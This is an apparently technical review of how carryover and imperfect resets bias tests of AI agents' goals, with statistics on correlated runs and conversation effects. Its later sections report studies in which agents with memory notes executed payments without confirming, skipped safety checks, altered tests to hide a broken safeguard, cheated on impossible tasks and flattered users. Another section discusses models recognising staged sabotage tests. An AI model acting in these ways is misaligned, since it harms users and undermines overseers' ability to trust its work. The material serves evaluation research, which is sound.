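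The experimenters rewrote the calculations so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. The change slowed the server. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds, up from 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option for SGLang, a program for running models on servers.

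This leftover variation is a poor substitute for random sampling because it appears only where two options are nearly tied. A tester who asks for a one-word choice might get the same answer 1,000 times. Trials sent during the same period of low traffic may also share the same rounding, which creates a small period effect that the tester can't record or undo.

Small differences have much larger consequences when the agent takes many steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a reported fault in real software. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 runs in total. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to 0 never reduced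 the variation. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and could end up following different strategies.

Setting the temperature to 0 can also change how well an agent performs. In one scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0, while Devstral-2 scored almost the same at both settings. Testers who use temperature 0 for repeatability should check that the agent still behaves as it does in normal use.

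### Resets that reproduce the same run

In the original Arcade Learning Environment, every game started in the same state and contained no randomness, so an agent could score well by memorising a sequence of button presses, without needing to look at the screen. Running such an agent again from the start produces the same score.

Machado and colleagues added "sticky actions" to prevent agents from succeeding by replaying a memorised sequence of actions. With a set probability, usually 0.25, the emulator repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it has just chosen. If every action in a memorised sequence differs from the one before it, the emulator executes the first 20 as planned with probability 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. An agent that watches the screen can correct for the repeated actions.

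Papers disagree somewhat about how much sticky actions harm agents that don't exploit determinism. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) summarises the results of Machado and colleagues as showing that sticky actions drastically affect an algorithm that exploits determinism but do not harm agents with more robust policies, such as DQN. *Dopamine* (2018) reports that sticky actions typically lowered the scores of both DQN and a stronger agent, Rainbow. Rainbow still scored higher than DQN, and in Space Invaders it seemed to do better with sticky actions.

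Sticky actions make repeated runs from one saved state differ, but they also make the agent clumsier, which weakens the evidence about its goal. Suppose they changed the probabilities in the CoinRun example from 80% and 20% to 70% and 30%. The likelihood ratio of one run toward the coin would fall from 4 to 2.3, and five such runs out of five would favour the coin hypothesis by only about 69 to 1 instead of 1,024 to 1. New levels avoid this problem, so sticky actions are mainly useful for testing whether the agent's choice of direction survives small disturbances.

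### States that the agent would not have reached

One objection to loading states that the agent would never reach by itself is that its response is little evidence of what it pursues in ordinary use. Another, mainly for language models, is that the model may recognise the situation as staged and respond to that.

An unusual state is informative if the goal hypotheses predict different behaviour there, so the first objection is weaker than it looks. The CoinRun levels with a passable end wall were unlike any in training, yet they were the ones that revealed the agents' goal. The main difficulty is that figures such as 80% and 20%, if the tester estimated them on ordinary levels, may not hold on unusual ones. If possible, the tester should run agents with known goals on the same unusual levels and use the rates from those runs.

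There is more evidence on the second objection. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice text that someone has inserted into their side of a conversation. They generated 1,527 low-stakes questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept only those that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for one of the options into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn. Afterwards they asked the model whether someone else had written any of its side of the conversation.

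Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions that argued against its usual preference, depending on where they were, and it never flagged untouched text. With the most explicit prompting, it detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. It often returned to its usual preference without flagging anything. When the insertion was an earlier turn, it did this in 28% of cases, and in 4% it flagged the insertion but still went along with it. Asking a model whether it noticed an insertion is therefore not enough to show whether the insertion worked.

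A model may return to its usual preference without having recognised the insertion. Models resisted inserted text much more when it opposed their preference than when it agreed, so they may simply have stable preferences. Wang and colleagues could not separate the two explanations from behaviour alone. If stable preferences are the cause, the result is reassuring for testers, because the staged turn did not hide what the model prefers.

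Some of the signs that a model did not write a text come from the tester's own software. When Inspect, the framework Wang and colleagues used, reloaded saved messages from GPT-5.2, it inserted formatting tags that were visible only in the raw requests. The reset was incomplete because the model received slightly different text from what had been saved. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue, and removing them changed how often models denied writing the text. The answers are also unreliable in other ways. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing almost all the coding runs it was shown, including most of its own successful ones.

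Models rarely mention unprompted that a conversation has been altered. In another experiment, with 14 models and 2,772 items, Wang and colleagues replaced a turn in a conversation and only asked the model to continue. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were the only models that ever remarked on the replacement, and they seldom did. Newer models may notice such changes more often.

Text inserted into a model's context can affect the model even if it doesn't remark on it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave five models responses to the same 20 prompts, some written by the model itself and some by the others. They measured entropy, which is low when a model is nearly certain of the next token and high when it spreads its probability over many. Every model had the lowest entropy on its own text. The gap was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and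 reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion. A gap of 0.4 nats is like choosing among about 1.5 times as many equally likely tokens. If a similar effect appears in the choices a tester records, prefilled answers will look less certain than the model's usual ones and the likelihood ratios will be closer to 1.

Recognition matters most when the test looks for bad behaviour. In one type of test, evaluators give a model the beginning of a run in which it appears to have already done something harmful, and see whether it continues. When Wang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 about such runs, it answered that 88% of them were not its own. They did not compare these with harmful runs the model had really produced, so some of the answers may reflect its objection to the content rather than recognition.

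Suppose, for example, that a model with a goal of sabotage would continue a harmful run 60% of the time and a well-behaved model 5% of the time. If neither recognises the staging, ten refusals in ten runs favour the well-behaved hypothesis by about 5,700 to 1. If both recognise it in 88% of runs and then always refuse, the same ten refusals favour it by only about 2 to 1. This case is pessimistic, since models seldom say unprompted that they have noticed an insertion, but a clean record may be weak evidence of good behaviour if the staging is obvious.

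More realistic staging helps to some extent. Souly and colleagues copied the tools and prompts of a real coding assistant into their version of Petri. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model could distinguish these tests from real use only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the sabotage scenarios, all the models still rated the tests as more test-like than real use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) also added measures to make tests more realistic.

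Rollback avoids much of the problem if the model wrote the earlier turns itself. A tester can run many natural conversations until one reaches the rare situation, save it and start as many clones from there as needed. If the situation arises once in 1,000 conversations, finding it takes many runs, but the tester has to find it only once. However, all the clones then share the peculiarities of that one conversation.

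### What repeated runs are worth

Runs that share a starting point are correlated even if every reset is perfect. If a tester runs each of five prompts 20 times, the wording of one prompt may favor a certain answer in all 20 of its runs. The intraclass correlation ρ measures this similarity. It is 0 if runs of the same prompt are no more alike than runs of different prompts, and 1 if every run of a prompt gives the same response.

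The average of *m* runs of one prompt has a variance of

(σ² / *m*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where σ² is the variance of a single run. The second factor comes from adding up the correlations between each run and the *m* − 1 others. It is called the design effect, and dividing the number of runs by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry as much information. With 20 runs per prompt and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 100 runs count as about 15.

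| Prompts | Runs of each | Total runs | Design effect at ρ = 0.3 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 6.7 | 15 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 2.2 | 45 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 300.7 | 17 |

Running the same five prompts more times could never raise the effective sample size above 5 / 0.3, or about 17. If an agent picks one object in 80 of the 100 runs, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, compared with 4 for independent runs. This correction matters when the tester wants to know how the agent responds to prompts of that kind in general. If the claim is only about those five prompts, the effective sample size is 100.

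Runs collected by Bjarnason and colleagues give an idea of how large ρ can be. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved a task on 34.4% of attempts. If all the tasks had been equally hard, it would have solved 88% of them at least once in five attempts and about 0.5% all five times. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, because the agent nearly always solved some tasks and nearly always failed others. A simple model in which difficulty varies between tasks roughly reproduces both figures with ρ at about 0.6. With that ρ, running each of the 500 tasks ten times gives about as much information about tasks of this kind as running 780 tasks once.

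Repeated runs are more valuable for comparing two agents on the same tasks, because task difficulty then affects both. DeepSWE-preview's ten scores in that scaffold had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so their average has a standard error of about 0.5 points. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that improvements of two or three points in a single run may be noise. They recommend running each task several times and calculating beforehand how many runs are needed to detect the expected difference.

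Ignoring the design effect doesn't always change the conclusion. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, asked four models whether a correlation showed cause and effect, in both academic and business settings. Each model gave 60 answers per setting, based on six scenarios, and the statistical test treated all 60 as independent. With ten answers per scenario and ρ = 0.3, they would count as about 16 independent answers. The models were suitably cautious in at least 91.7% of academic answers and at most 18.3% of business ones. That gap would be clear even with 16 independent answers per setting, but a 10-point gap would not be.

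### Clones as one subject

All clones of an agent are copies of one subject, so the formula for prompts also applies to training runs. If a developer trains one agent and a tester runs 10,000 clones of it on 10,000 different levels, the tester can measure that agent's behavior very precisely, but the sample still contains only one training run.

Testing clones of one agent is enough if the question is about that agent. A company that deploys a language model to millions of users usually deploys copies of the same weights, and tests on clones are tests of those weights. To find out whether a training method produces agents with a certain goal, the tester needs several separately trained agents, like those of Langosco and colleagues, because the random starting weights and the order of the training data differ from one training run to the next.

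A few training runs put only a loose limit on how often a training method produces a different kind of agent. If a developer trains five agents and all five are end-seekers, the method could still produce something else in up to 45% of training runs, at 95% confidence. Testing more clones of those five agents would make each agent's classification more certain, but it would not lower the 45%.

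## Experiments on carryover within one conversation

To measure carryover in a language model, an experimenter can ask the same question in a fresh conversation and after other questions and answers, then compare the responses. The experimenter can write the earlier answers or let the model generate them. Writing them allows the experimenter to change one thing at a time, but the model may respond differently to inserted text than to its own. Generated answers are more realistic, but they make cause harder to establish, because a model that answers "yes" to two questions in a row might have answered "yes" to the second anyway.

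Most of these experiments test judgments, such as whether a piece of code is good enough to use. Companies now use language models as judges, and it is cheaper to judge many items in one conversation than to start a new one for each.

### A history of "yes" or "no"

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), short for "accumulated message effects on LLM judgments", is the largest of the experiments. Twelve models judged 63 items, deciding whether pieces of code were ready for production, whether forum comments were appropriate or whether meals were healthy. Each model judged each item ten times in a fresh conversation and ten times after each of 12 prepared histories. The histories contained 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgments, with answers that were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. The plan was for 8,190 calls per model, but usage quotas cut short the runs of two Gemini models and a full disk interrupted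 another model's run, so the total was 84,088.

Temkit scored each combination of model, item and history. After a mostly-yes history, the score is the change in the share of "yes" answers compared with the fresh conversation. After a mostly-no or balanced history, it is the change in the share of "no" answers. The average over 8,387 combinations was −0.054, a drop of about five percentage points. Dividing that average by the standard deviation of the scores gives an effect size, *d*, of −0.17 (95% confidence interval −0.21 to −0.13), which is small by the usual conventions. Ten of the 12 models had a statistically significant shift. Nine were negative, from −0.17 for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 to −0.34 for GPT-4.1 Nano, and one was positive, at +0.19 for Qwen3 4B.

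Temkit interprets the negative average as a move toward "no", but under the scoring rule, a negative score after a mostly-no history means that "no" became less common.

| History | Average score | Change in "yes" answers under the scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | up 11 points |
| Evenly split | −0.101 | up 10 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | up 5 points |

Under the rule, every kind of history made "yes" more common, by about nine points on average. The headline figure is smaller because more "yes" answers lower the score in two rows and raise it in the third. Two other results in the paper fit this reading. In a follow-up on code review, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B were more likely to begin with "Yes" after either kind of one-sided history. In one set of examples, Nano rejected each of five rude or inflammatory comments in all ten trials in fresh conversations,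 but approved each one in all ten trials after a mostly-no history.

Unless Temkit calculated the scores by some other rule, the results show that earlier judgments change later ones, but not that models follow their earlier judgments. A tester can't use the study to predict the direction of the shift.

The length of the history made almost no difference, with a correlation of −0.001 between the number of earlier judgments and the score. The shortest history had five judgments, so the shift may already be complete after one or two. In the follow-up, however, Llama's probability of answering "Yes" kept rising as the history grew from 5 to 50 judgments, by 0.04 after mostly-no histories and 0.13 after mostly-yes ones.

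Temkit also tested whether the position of one-sided judgments matters by placing five of them at the start, at the end or throughout a conversation of 50 judgments. The average scores were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38, and Temkit concludes that position is irrelevant. However, the other 45 judgments were evenly split, and the same two models averaged about −0.38 on the same kind of task when all 50 were evenly split. The five one-sided judgments may have added nothing, so the test is weak evidence about where in a conversation carryover comes from.

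A control experiment replaced the earlier judgments with 50 general-knowledge questions and their answers. The score for code review moved closer to zero, from −0.30 to −0.05 for Nano and from −0.45 to −0.18 for Llama. Most of the shift therefore came from the earlier judgments rather than from having any earlier text, though Llama still shifted noticeably after unrelated facts.

The software could not interpret 7.09% of all responses as "yes" or "no", including 22% of those from Claude Opus 4.6, which often gave long conditional answers. The rate differed between conditions, from 6.29% after mostly-no histories to 9.71% in fresh conversations. If each of these responses had counted as whichever answer shrinks the effect most, *d* would have been −0.03. If each had counted as whichever answer enlarges it most, *d* would have been −0.32. Both extremes are unlikely, but the first would leave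 almost no effect.

### Items that the model is unsure of

The shift was larger on items where a model's answers varied even in fresh conversations. Temkit grouped the combinations by how much the ten fresh answers varied.

| Ten fresh answers to the item | Combinations | Average score | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 6,203 | −0.041 | −0.15 |
| Split about 80 to 20 or more unevenly | 444 | −0.092 | −0.21 |
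| Split more evenly than that | 432 | −0.135 | −0.36 |

In percentage points, scores on the most uncertain items shifted more than three times as much as scores on the settled ones. The ratio in *d* is smaller because scores on uncertain items also vary more.

Part of the explanation may be arithmetic. A model's preference for an answer can be expressed in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. If earlier text adds 0.5 to the log-odds of "yes", the probability of "yes" rises from 50% to 62% on one item, but only from 99% to 99.4% on another. The effect would be much easier to see on the first item, even if the model were equally susceptible on both.

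Temkit also reports a correlation of 0.47 between a model's uncertainty about an item and the absolute size of the shift. That figure overstates the relationship, because chance alone produces larger differences on uncertain items. If an item's true rate is 50%, two sets of ten fresh answers differ by about 18 percentage points on average. Temkit's estimate that history changed the majority answer in 15.3% of combinations has the same problem, since some of those answers would also have changed between two fresh sets. The averages in the table are more reliable because they keep the direction of each shift, so random differences tend to cancel.

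Testers can't easily tell from reading an item whether a model is unsure about it. Temkit labelled a third of the items as ambiguous, but in 79% of the cases where a model judged one of these, it gave the same answer in every fresh conversation. To find out which choices an agent is unsure about, testers need to repeat them in fresh conversations.

Experiments on pressure from other people show a similar pattern, although they don't involve a model's own answers. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) adapts Solomon Asch's psychology experiments on group conformity. Pressure considerably shifted the choice between "complicated" and "complex" but did not affect the choice between "complicated" and "intuitive". *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) measured how easily four models changed their view of 12 health claims when shown conflicting evidence.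 All four barely changed their view of claims that were clearly false.

### Switching one earlier answer

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, isolated the effect of a single answer. The experiment used six yes/no questions about each of 120 entities. The model saw one question, an answer that Armstrong had inserted, and then a second question about the same entity. For example, "Is chess a sport?" might come before "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Asking every pair in both orders gave 30 ordered pairs per entity and 3,600 in total.

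Armstrong ran each pair once with "Yes" as the first answer and once with "No". The two conversations differ in exactly one token, so any difference in the second answer comes from that token. The coupling of a pair is

κ(*q*₁, *q*₂) = ℓ(*q*₂ | first answer Yes) − ℓ(*q*₂ | first answer No)

where ℓ is the log-odds that the model answers "Yes" to the second question. If the model would answer "Yes" 40% of the time after a "No", a coupling of 1 means it would do so 64% of the time after a "Yes". A coupling of 0 means that the first answer has no effect.

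All 22 models in the study, from 0.5 billion to about 73 billion parameters, showed coupling. In 21 of them, switching the first answer changed the probability of "Yes" on the second by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. In Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest, the average change was 71 points.

The effect has a common source inside each model. A model's internal state at each token is a long list of numbers, and a direction is a fixed pattern of changes to that list. For each question, Armstrong subtracted the state after "No" from the state after "Yes", then averaged these differences across questions to get one direction per model. Holding the state at a typical value along that direction, in the layers where later tokens pick up the earlier answer, left at most 17% of the coupling in any model. Doing the same with a random direction left 75% to 106% in the instruction-tuned models.

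The shared direction can push the second answer toward either "Yes" or "No". In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, most pairs had negative coupling, so a "Yes" to the first question made a "Yes" to the second less likely. Some of this makes sense, since a model that has called chess a sport has some reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But the sign also depended on training. Armstrong added the same step along the direction to each model and checked whether the second answer moved toward "Yes" or "No". The answer moved the opposite way on 0% to 21% of questions in the three base models, and on 14% to 49% in their instruction-tuned versions.

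The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, could also reverse the sign. When the prompt told Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to answer as a member of the public taking a survey, 12% of pairs had positive coupling, compared with 81% when it told the model to be a helpful assistant. Testers therefore can't assume that carryover measured under one system prompt will be the same under another. In five other models, though, much the same parts of the network carried the effect under both prompts.

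Removing the direction is not a practical substitute for starting a new conversation, because it requires access to the model's internals. In two Qwen3 models, it also changed answers to questions asked alone. Even with a gentler version of the method, only 60% and 66% of those answers stayed on the same side.

Armstrong's questions are all yes/no, and the first answers are inserted, including some that the model would never have given. As the previous section described, models sometimes resist text that contradicts their usual preference, so coupling from a model's real answers could be stronger or weaker than coupling from inserted ones.

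### Answers that the model produces itself

Temkit also ran a smaller test in which the model's own answers formed the history. Three models, GPT-4.1 Nano, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3.5 4B, judged the 21 items of each domain in one conversation. In the fixed order, the clearly good items came first, then the ambiguous ones, then the clearly bad ones. In the balanced order, good and bad items alternated.

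In the fixed order, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by the 14th item. Temkit suggests that each run of answers reinforced itself, but also notes that the bad items came last, so the share would have risen even without carryover. The comparison with fresh conversations supports the explanation based on item order. The average score in the fixed order was −0.015, not significantly different from zero, though opposite shifts in the first and second halves could have cancelled each other out.

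The balanced order showed no trend over the conversation, but its average score was −0.116, and the difference between the two orders was statistically significant. Alternating the items spread the "no" answers evenly but did not remove carryover in this test, since the answers still differed from those the models gave in fresh conversations. A later section covers other uses of balanced ordering.

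In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which the model answered every question itself. They tracked refusals, sycophancy (agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right) and hallucination, which they defined as any wrong answer. For each of six datasets, they generated 100 conversations of 20 turns with each of three open models, and marked whether each answer showed the behaviour.

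They then counted how often one kind of answer followed another. For a set of harmful requests called Do-Not-Answer, the average probabilities across the three models were:

| Current answer | Next answer is a refusal | Next answer is not a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Not a refusal | 0.30 | 0.70 |

This is a transition matrix, and its trace is the sum of the two probabilities of giving the same type of answer again, here 0.89 + 0.70 = 1.59. If the current answer gave no information about the next one, the two rows would be identical and the trace would be 1. Any excess over 1 is the difference between the rows, so in this example a refusal is 59 percentage points more likely after a refusal than after a non-refusal. A trace below 1 would mean that the model tends to alternate.

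The average trace over the six datasets was 1.31. The traces were 1.57 and 1.59 for the two refusal datasets, 1.33 and 1.14 for the two sycophancy datasets, and 1.13 and 1.12 for the two hallucination datasets. If each answer depends only on the previous one, an answer's influence shrinks by the same factor every turn. For Do-Not-Answer, a gap of 59 points after one turn would fall to about 35 after two and 21 after three.

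A trace above 1 shows that answers persist, but not that earlier answers cause later ones. Simhi and colleagues ordered the questions so that each was similar to the one before. This keeps the conversation coherent, but neighbouring questions would then tend to get the same answer anyway. Suppose a model ignores its history, refuses 90% of requests on half the topics and 30% on the other half, and receives several requests on one topic before moving on to another. The pairs of neighbouring answers within topics would have a trace of about 1.38, higher than the average in the study. This is the shared-cause problem from the first section, with the topic as the shared cause.

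Shuffling the questions so that neighbours were unrelated weakened the persistence. Simhi and colleagues conclude that carryover depends on a coherent conversation, but shuffling would also weaken the persistence if it came from similarity between neighbouring questions. A better control would be to ask the same questions in the same order, each in a fresh conversation, and subtract the resulting trace. They also found that the model's internal states for refusing and not refusing are far apart, and that larger separations go with higher traces (a correlation of 0.78). This separation could occur whether the persistence is caused by the conversation history or the topic.

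The model's own answers can also be easy to overturn. In Okumura's experiment, the models' first answers were rarely cautious about cause and effect when giving business advice. When Okumura then briefly asked them, in the same conversation, to reconsider from the perspective of cause and effect, between 71.4% and 100% of the new answers were suitably cautious. This shows that a specific request can outweigh an earlier answer, but not what would happen if the tester simply asked again.

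### A change of stated attitude

The experiment closest to a test of preferences comes from social psychology. People who agree to write an essay against their own view often move toward the essay's position afterwards, especially if they believe they chose to write it. One explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a view that conflicts with one's behaviour.

In *Kernels of Selfhood* (PNAS, 2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o would do the same. In their first study, the model wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 on the normal distribution in statistics. After each essay, in the same conversation, it rated Putin's leadership and effect on Russia on four seven-point scales. The researchers told the model that the ratings were an unrelated task and asked for its true view, not one based on the essay.

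Ratings were still 2.2 standard deviations higher after a favourable essay than after the statistics essay, and 1.8 lower after a critical one. Lehr and colleagues note that these effects are much larger than those in similar experiments on people. The comparison is not quite fair, because people differ from one another while all 150 essays came from one model, and a smaller spread makes the same shift larger in standard deviations. The more useful result for testers is that an explicit instruction to ignore the earlier task did not prevent carryover.

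In the second study, with 900 essays, the researchers either told the model which kind of essay to write or said it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful. The gap in ratings between favourable and critical essays was about a third wider when the model was nominally free to choose. To check whether the freely chosen essays were just better, the researchers had Claude 3.5 rate the essays' quality. Allowing for these ratings did not reduce the effect of choice.

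Lehr and colleagues considered a simpler explanation for part of the result, a "context window effect". A language model continues the text in front of it, so positive text about Putin makes further positive text more likely. They argue that this can't explain why choice matters, and that GPT-4o shows something functionally similar to a human sense of self.

In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins and colleagues disagreed. They found that GPT-4o's ratings followed an essay's tone whether or not GPT-4o had written it, and argued that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can have extreme effects even if the model has no sense of self. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues answered that they had claimed only that the model mimics human dissonance, not that it is sentient. They also presented new data that they say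 invalidate Cummins and colleagues' evidence.

Whichever side of this dispute is right, testers should remove the essay from the context before they ask about preferences. The dispute does affect what else they should remove. If the tone of any nearby text is enough to shift an answer, the tester's own material can shift it as much as the agent's can. If choice makes the effect stronger, it is a bigger problem for tests of goals than for tests of judgment, because goal tests usually let the agent choose.

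The effect may not be general, since the study covered one politician and one model, GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) simulated classic experiments on attitude change, with language models playing the participants. The simplest simulated participant, with no built-in theory of attitude change, showed no change in any condition. This does not contradict Lehr and colleagues, because the model was playing a person and not reporting its own view, but it suggests that the effect depends on how the experimenter sets up the model.

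### Close choices in tests of goals

None of these studies tested what an agent pursues, so applying them to goal tests is an inference. The most plausible lesson is that close choices are the most exposed to carryover, and a tester needs those choices to distinguish two goal hypotheses that differ only in degree.

Suppose an agent in a maze can leave its route to collect a coin, and the tester wants to know whether the agent values the coin at 10 extra steps or 14. The agent follows the Boltzmann rule from an earlier section, and each step by which the coin's value exceeds the length of the detour adds 0.4 to the log-odds of taking it. A 2-step detour is nearly useless for the test because the agent takes the coin 96% of the time if it values it at 10 steps and 99% of the time if it values it at 14. A 12-step detour is much better because the probabilities are 31% and 69%, so seeing the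 agent take the coin once gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.2 in favour of 14 steps.

Now suppose that all the trials take place in one conversation, and that once the agent has taken a coin, its log-odds of taking another are 0.8 higher for the rest of the conversation. For the coin 2 steps away, this raises the probability of taking it from 96% to 98%. For the coin 12 steps away, it raises the probability from 31% to 50% and from 69% to 83%.

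If the agent takes the distant coin in all five trials, a tester who starts from even odds and assumes independence would calculate odds of about 55 to 1 in favour of 14 steps. Including the carryover lowers the odds to about 17 to 1. If the carryover had the same size but the opposite sign, as it did for many of Armstrong's pairs, the odds would be about 175 to 1. However, an agent of that kind would seldom take the coin five times in a row, and its record would tend to look like indifference even if it valued the coin at 14 steps. The tester can't correct for carryover without knowing its sign.

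Carryover is a smaller problem if the hypotheses predict opposite behaviour and the agent has a firm goal. A CoinRun agent that always runs to the end of the level is unlikely to change direction because of a moderate push. A language model with a settled preference may be similar. Wang and colleagues inserted contrary text that often failed to move models, but they tested only stable preferences, so testers can learn little from the experiment about preferences that are nearly balanced.

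Goals might also behave differently from judgments. Training may have made an agent's goals more stable than its opinions about code or meals, in which case close choices would be less prone to carryover than these studies suggest. On the other hand, carryover might be stronger in an agent that has spent many steps pursuing a goal, because its context contains far more of its own behaviour than that of a model that has answered one yes/no question.

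Starting a fresh conversation for every trial removes this form of carryover. It costs more, because the provider can't reuse its processing of the earlier conversation, so Temkit suggests prioritizing the items the model is least certain about. A tester who needs to keep trials in one conversation can measure the carryover by running the same close choice both in fresh conversations and after a typical history, under the agent's usual system prompt. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 63.5%, about the average shift on Temkit's most uncertain items, the tester would need roughly 215 trials of each kind for that one choice. Pooling several choices would reduce that number only if their shifts went in the same direction.

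## Experiments on agents that remember across sessions

Starting a new conversation doesn't reset an agent whose scaffold keeps notes, because the scaffold loads them into the new context before the agent sees its first query. Unlike earlier conversation left in the context, notes are written by the agent, which chooses what to include and can generalize beyond what happened.

### A harmless chore and an unrelated task

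In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of carryover in five Claude models and GPT-5.6. In the first session, an agent did one of 20 low-stakes coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent first asked for confirmation, a scripted user replied with one of six phrases, such as "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. Combining the 20 chores with the six phrases gave 120 versions of this session for each model.

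The agent then started a new session with the note, with the raw transcript of the first session, or with no memory. The new task was simulated but had high stakes, and inspecting the environment would reveal a reason to check with the user before acting. A model judge rated the stakes at a median of 2 out of 10 for the chores and 9 for the later tasks. Only the memory differed between conditions, so differences in the results measure carryover directly. The chores were all coding tasks, while the table shows how often the Claude models acted without asking in 100 everyday-life scenarios.

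| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 34% | 79% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 23% | 58% |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

In one scenario, a user asked Sonnet 4.6 to apply a payment configuration that would have sent about $1.2 million to an unverified account. When the model had no memory, it always held off or checked with the user first in ten runs, but when its memory contained a note from a file deletion, it applied the configuration without asking in all ten.

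In another version of the experiment, closer to a test of goals, the user asked the agent to "prioritize speed here" and never mentioned confirmation. A model judge classified 77% to 99% of the resulting notes, depending on the model, as recording a standing goal. Only 32 of 575 notes tied the request to that one task. With these notes, Sonnet 4.6 skipped an optional safety check in 72% of a set of coding tasks, compared with under 1% without memory.

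A tester who didn't know about the note could draw the wrong conclusion from such a run. Suppose the tester expects a safety-first agent to skip the check in 1% of runs and a speed-first agent to skip it in 80%. One skipped check then favours the speed-first hypothesis by 80 to 1. But if a note makes the safety-first agent skip the check in 72% of runs, the true ratio is about 1.1 to 1, and the skipped check is almost no evidence of which agent is being tested.

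Reading an agent's notes isn't enough to rule out carryover between sessions. Liang and colleagues had a model rate the scope of each permission note on a five-level scale, and 93% of notes were broader than the instruction behind them. Notes in the three narrowest levels still led to unsafe actions in 79% of runs, compared with 86% for the broadest level. GPT-5.6 wrote much narrower notes than the Claude models, but its notes still changed its behaviour in most of the settings.

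### Notes about feedback and tests

Notes also changed how the models judged people's work. In one experiment, a user described a painful event and asked for kindness, and the agent wrote a note. Later the agent had to choose between two poems, and the user said they had written the weaker one. Sonnet 5 preferred the user's poem in 84% of pairs with the note and 53% without memory. Notes from sessions with users who had suffered from uncritical feedback had the opposite effect. With these notes, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

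In the coding experiment, the agent first spent ten sessions fixing outdated tests for correct code. It then faced the reverse case, in which a correct test had caught a broken safeguard. In 77% to 82% of runs with their own notes, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.7 changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 3% to 12% of runs without memory. Fable 5 did this in 5% of runs with notes and in none without them.

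The form of the memory mattered more than its amount. Sonnet 5 hid the fault in 82% of runs when given its own note, but in only 0.8% when given the raw transcripts of the same ten sessions, slightly less often than with no memory. So extra text in the context can't explain the effect by itself. One possible explanation is that a note turns events into a rule, but transcripts also had large effects in other tasks, and Liang and colleagues don't yet know why.

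The number of earlier sessions had no consistent effect. Opus 4.8 hid the fault in 7% of runs after one session, 8% after five, 41% after ten and 18% after fifteen. Each figure comes from 600 runs that used only six notes. If runs that share a note have an intraclass correlation of 0.3, 600 runs give as much information as about 20 independent ones. The drop from 41% to 18% would then be about 1.6 standard errors, and chance differences between the notes could easily explain it.

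ImpossibleBench is a set of coding tasks whose tests an agent can pass only by violating the specification. On these tasks, notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% and Opus 4.7's by 19 percentage points. The rise for Opus 4.7 is harder to interpret because Liang and colleagues counted runs that reached the 300-message limit as not cheating. Among runs that finished, Opus 4.7 cheated in 88% without memory and 95% with notes, so most of its rise came from more runs finishing. The notes may still have caused the rise, because cheating can be the quickest way to finish.

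These experiments show that carryover through notes can be very large, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. Liang and colleagues designed each later task to fall outside the memory's scope, scripted the users' lines and loaded a single memory automatically, whereas deployed agents often have many notes and retrieve only some of them.

### Agents trained to learn between episodes

Carryover was a side effect in the experiments on notes, but some agents are trained to use it. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) introduced an early method for training recurrent networks this way. The agent plays several episodes in the same environment, such as one maze with a hidden target, and keeps its hidden activations from one episode to the next. The training program clears the activations only when the maze changes. Duan and colleagues call the whole series a trial, although each episode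 would be a trial in the sense of a single query and response.

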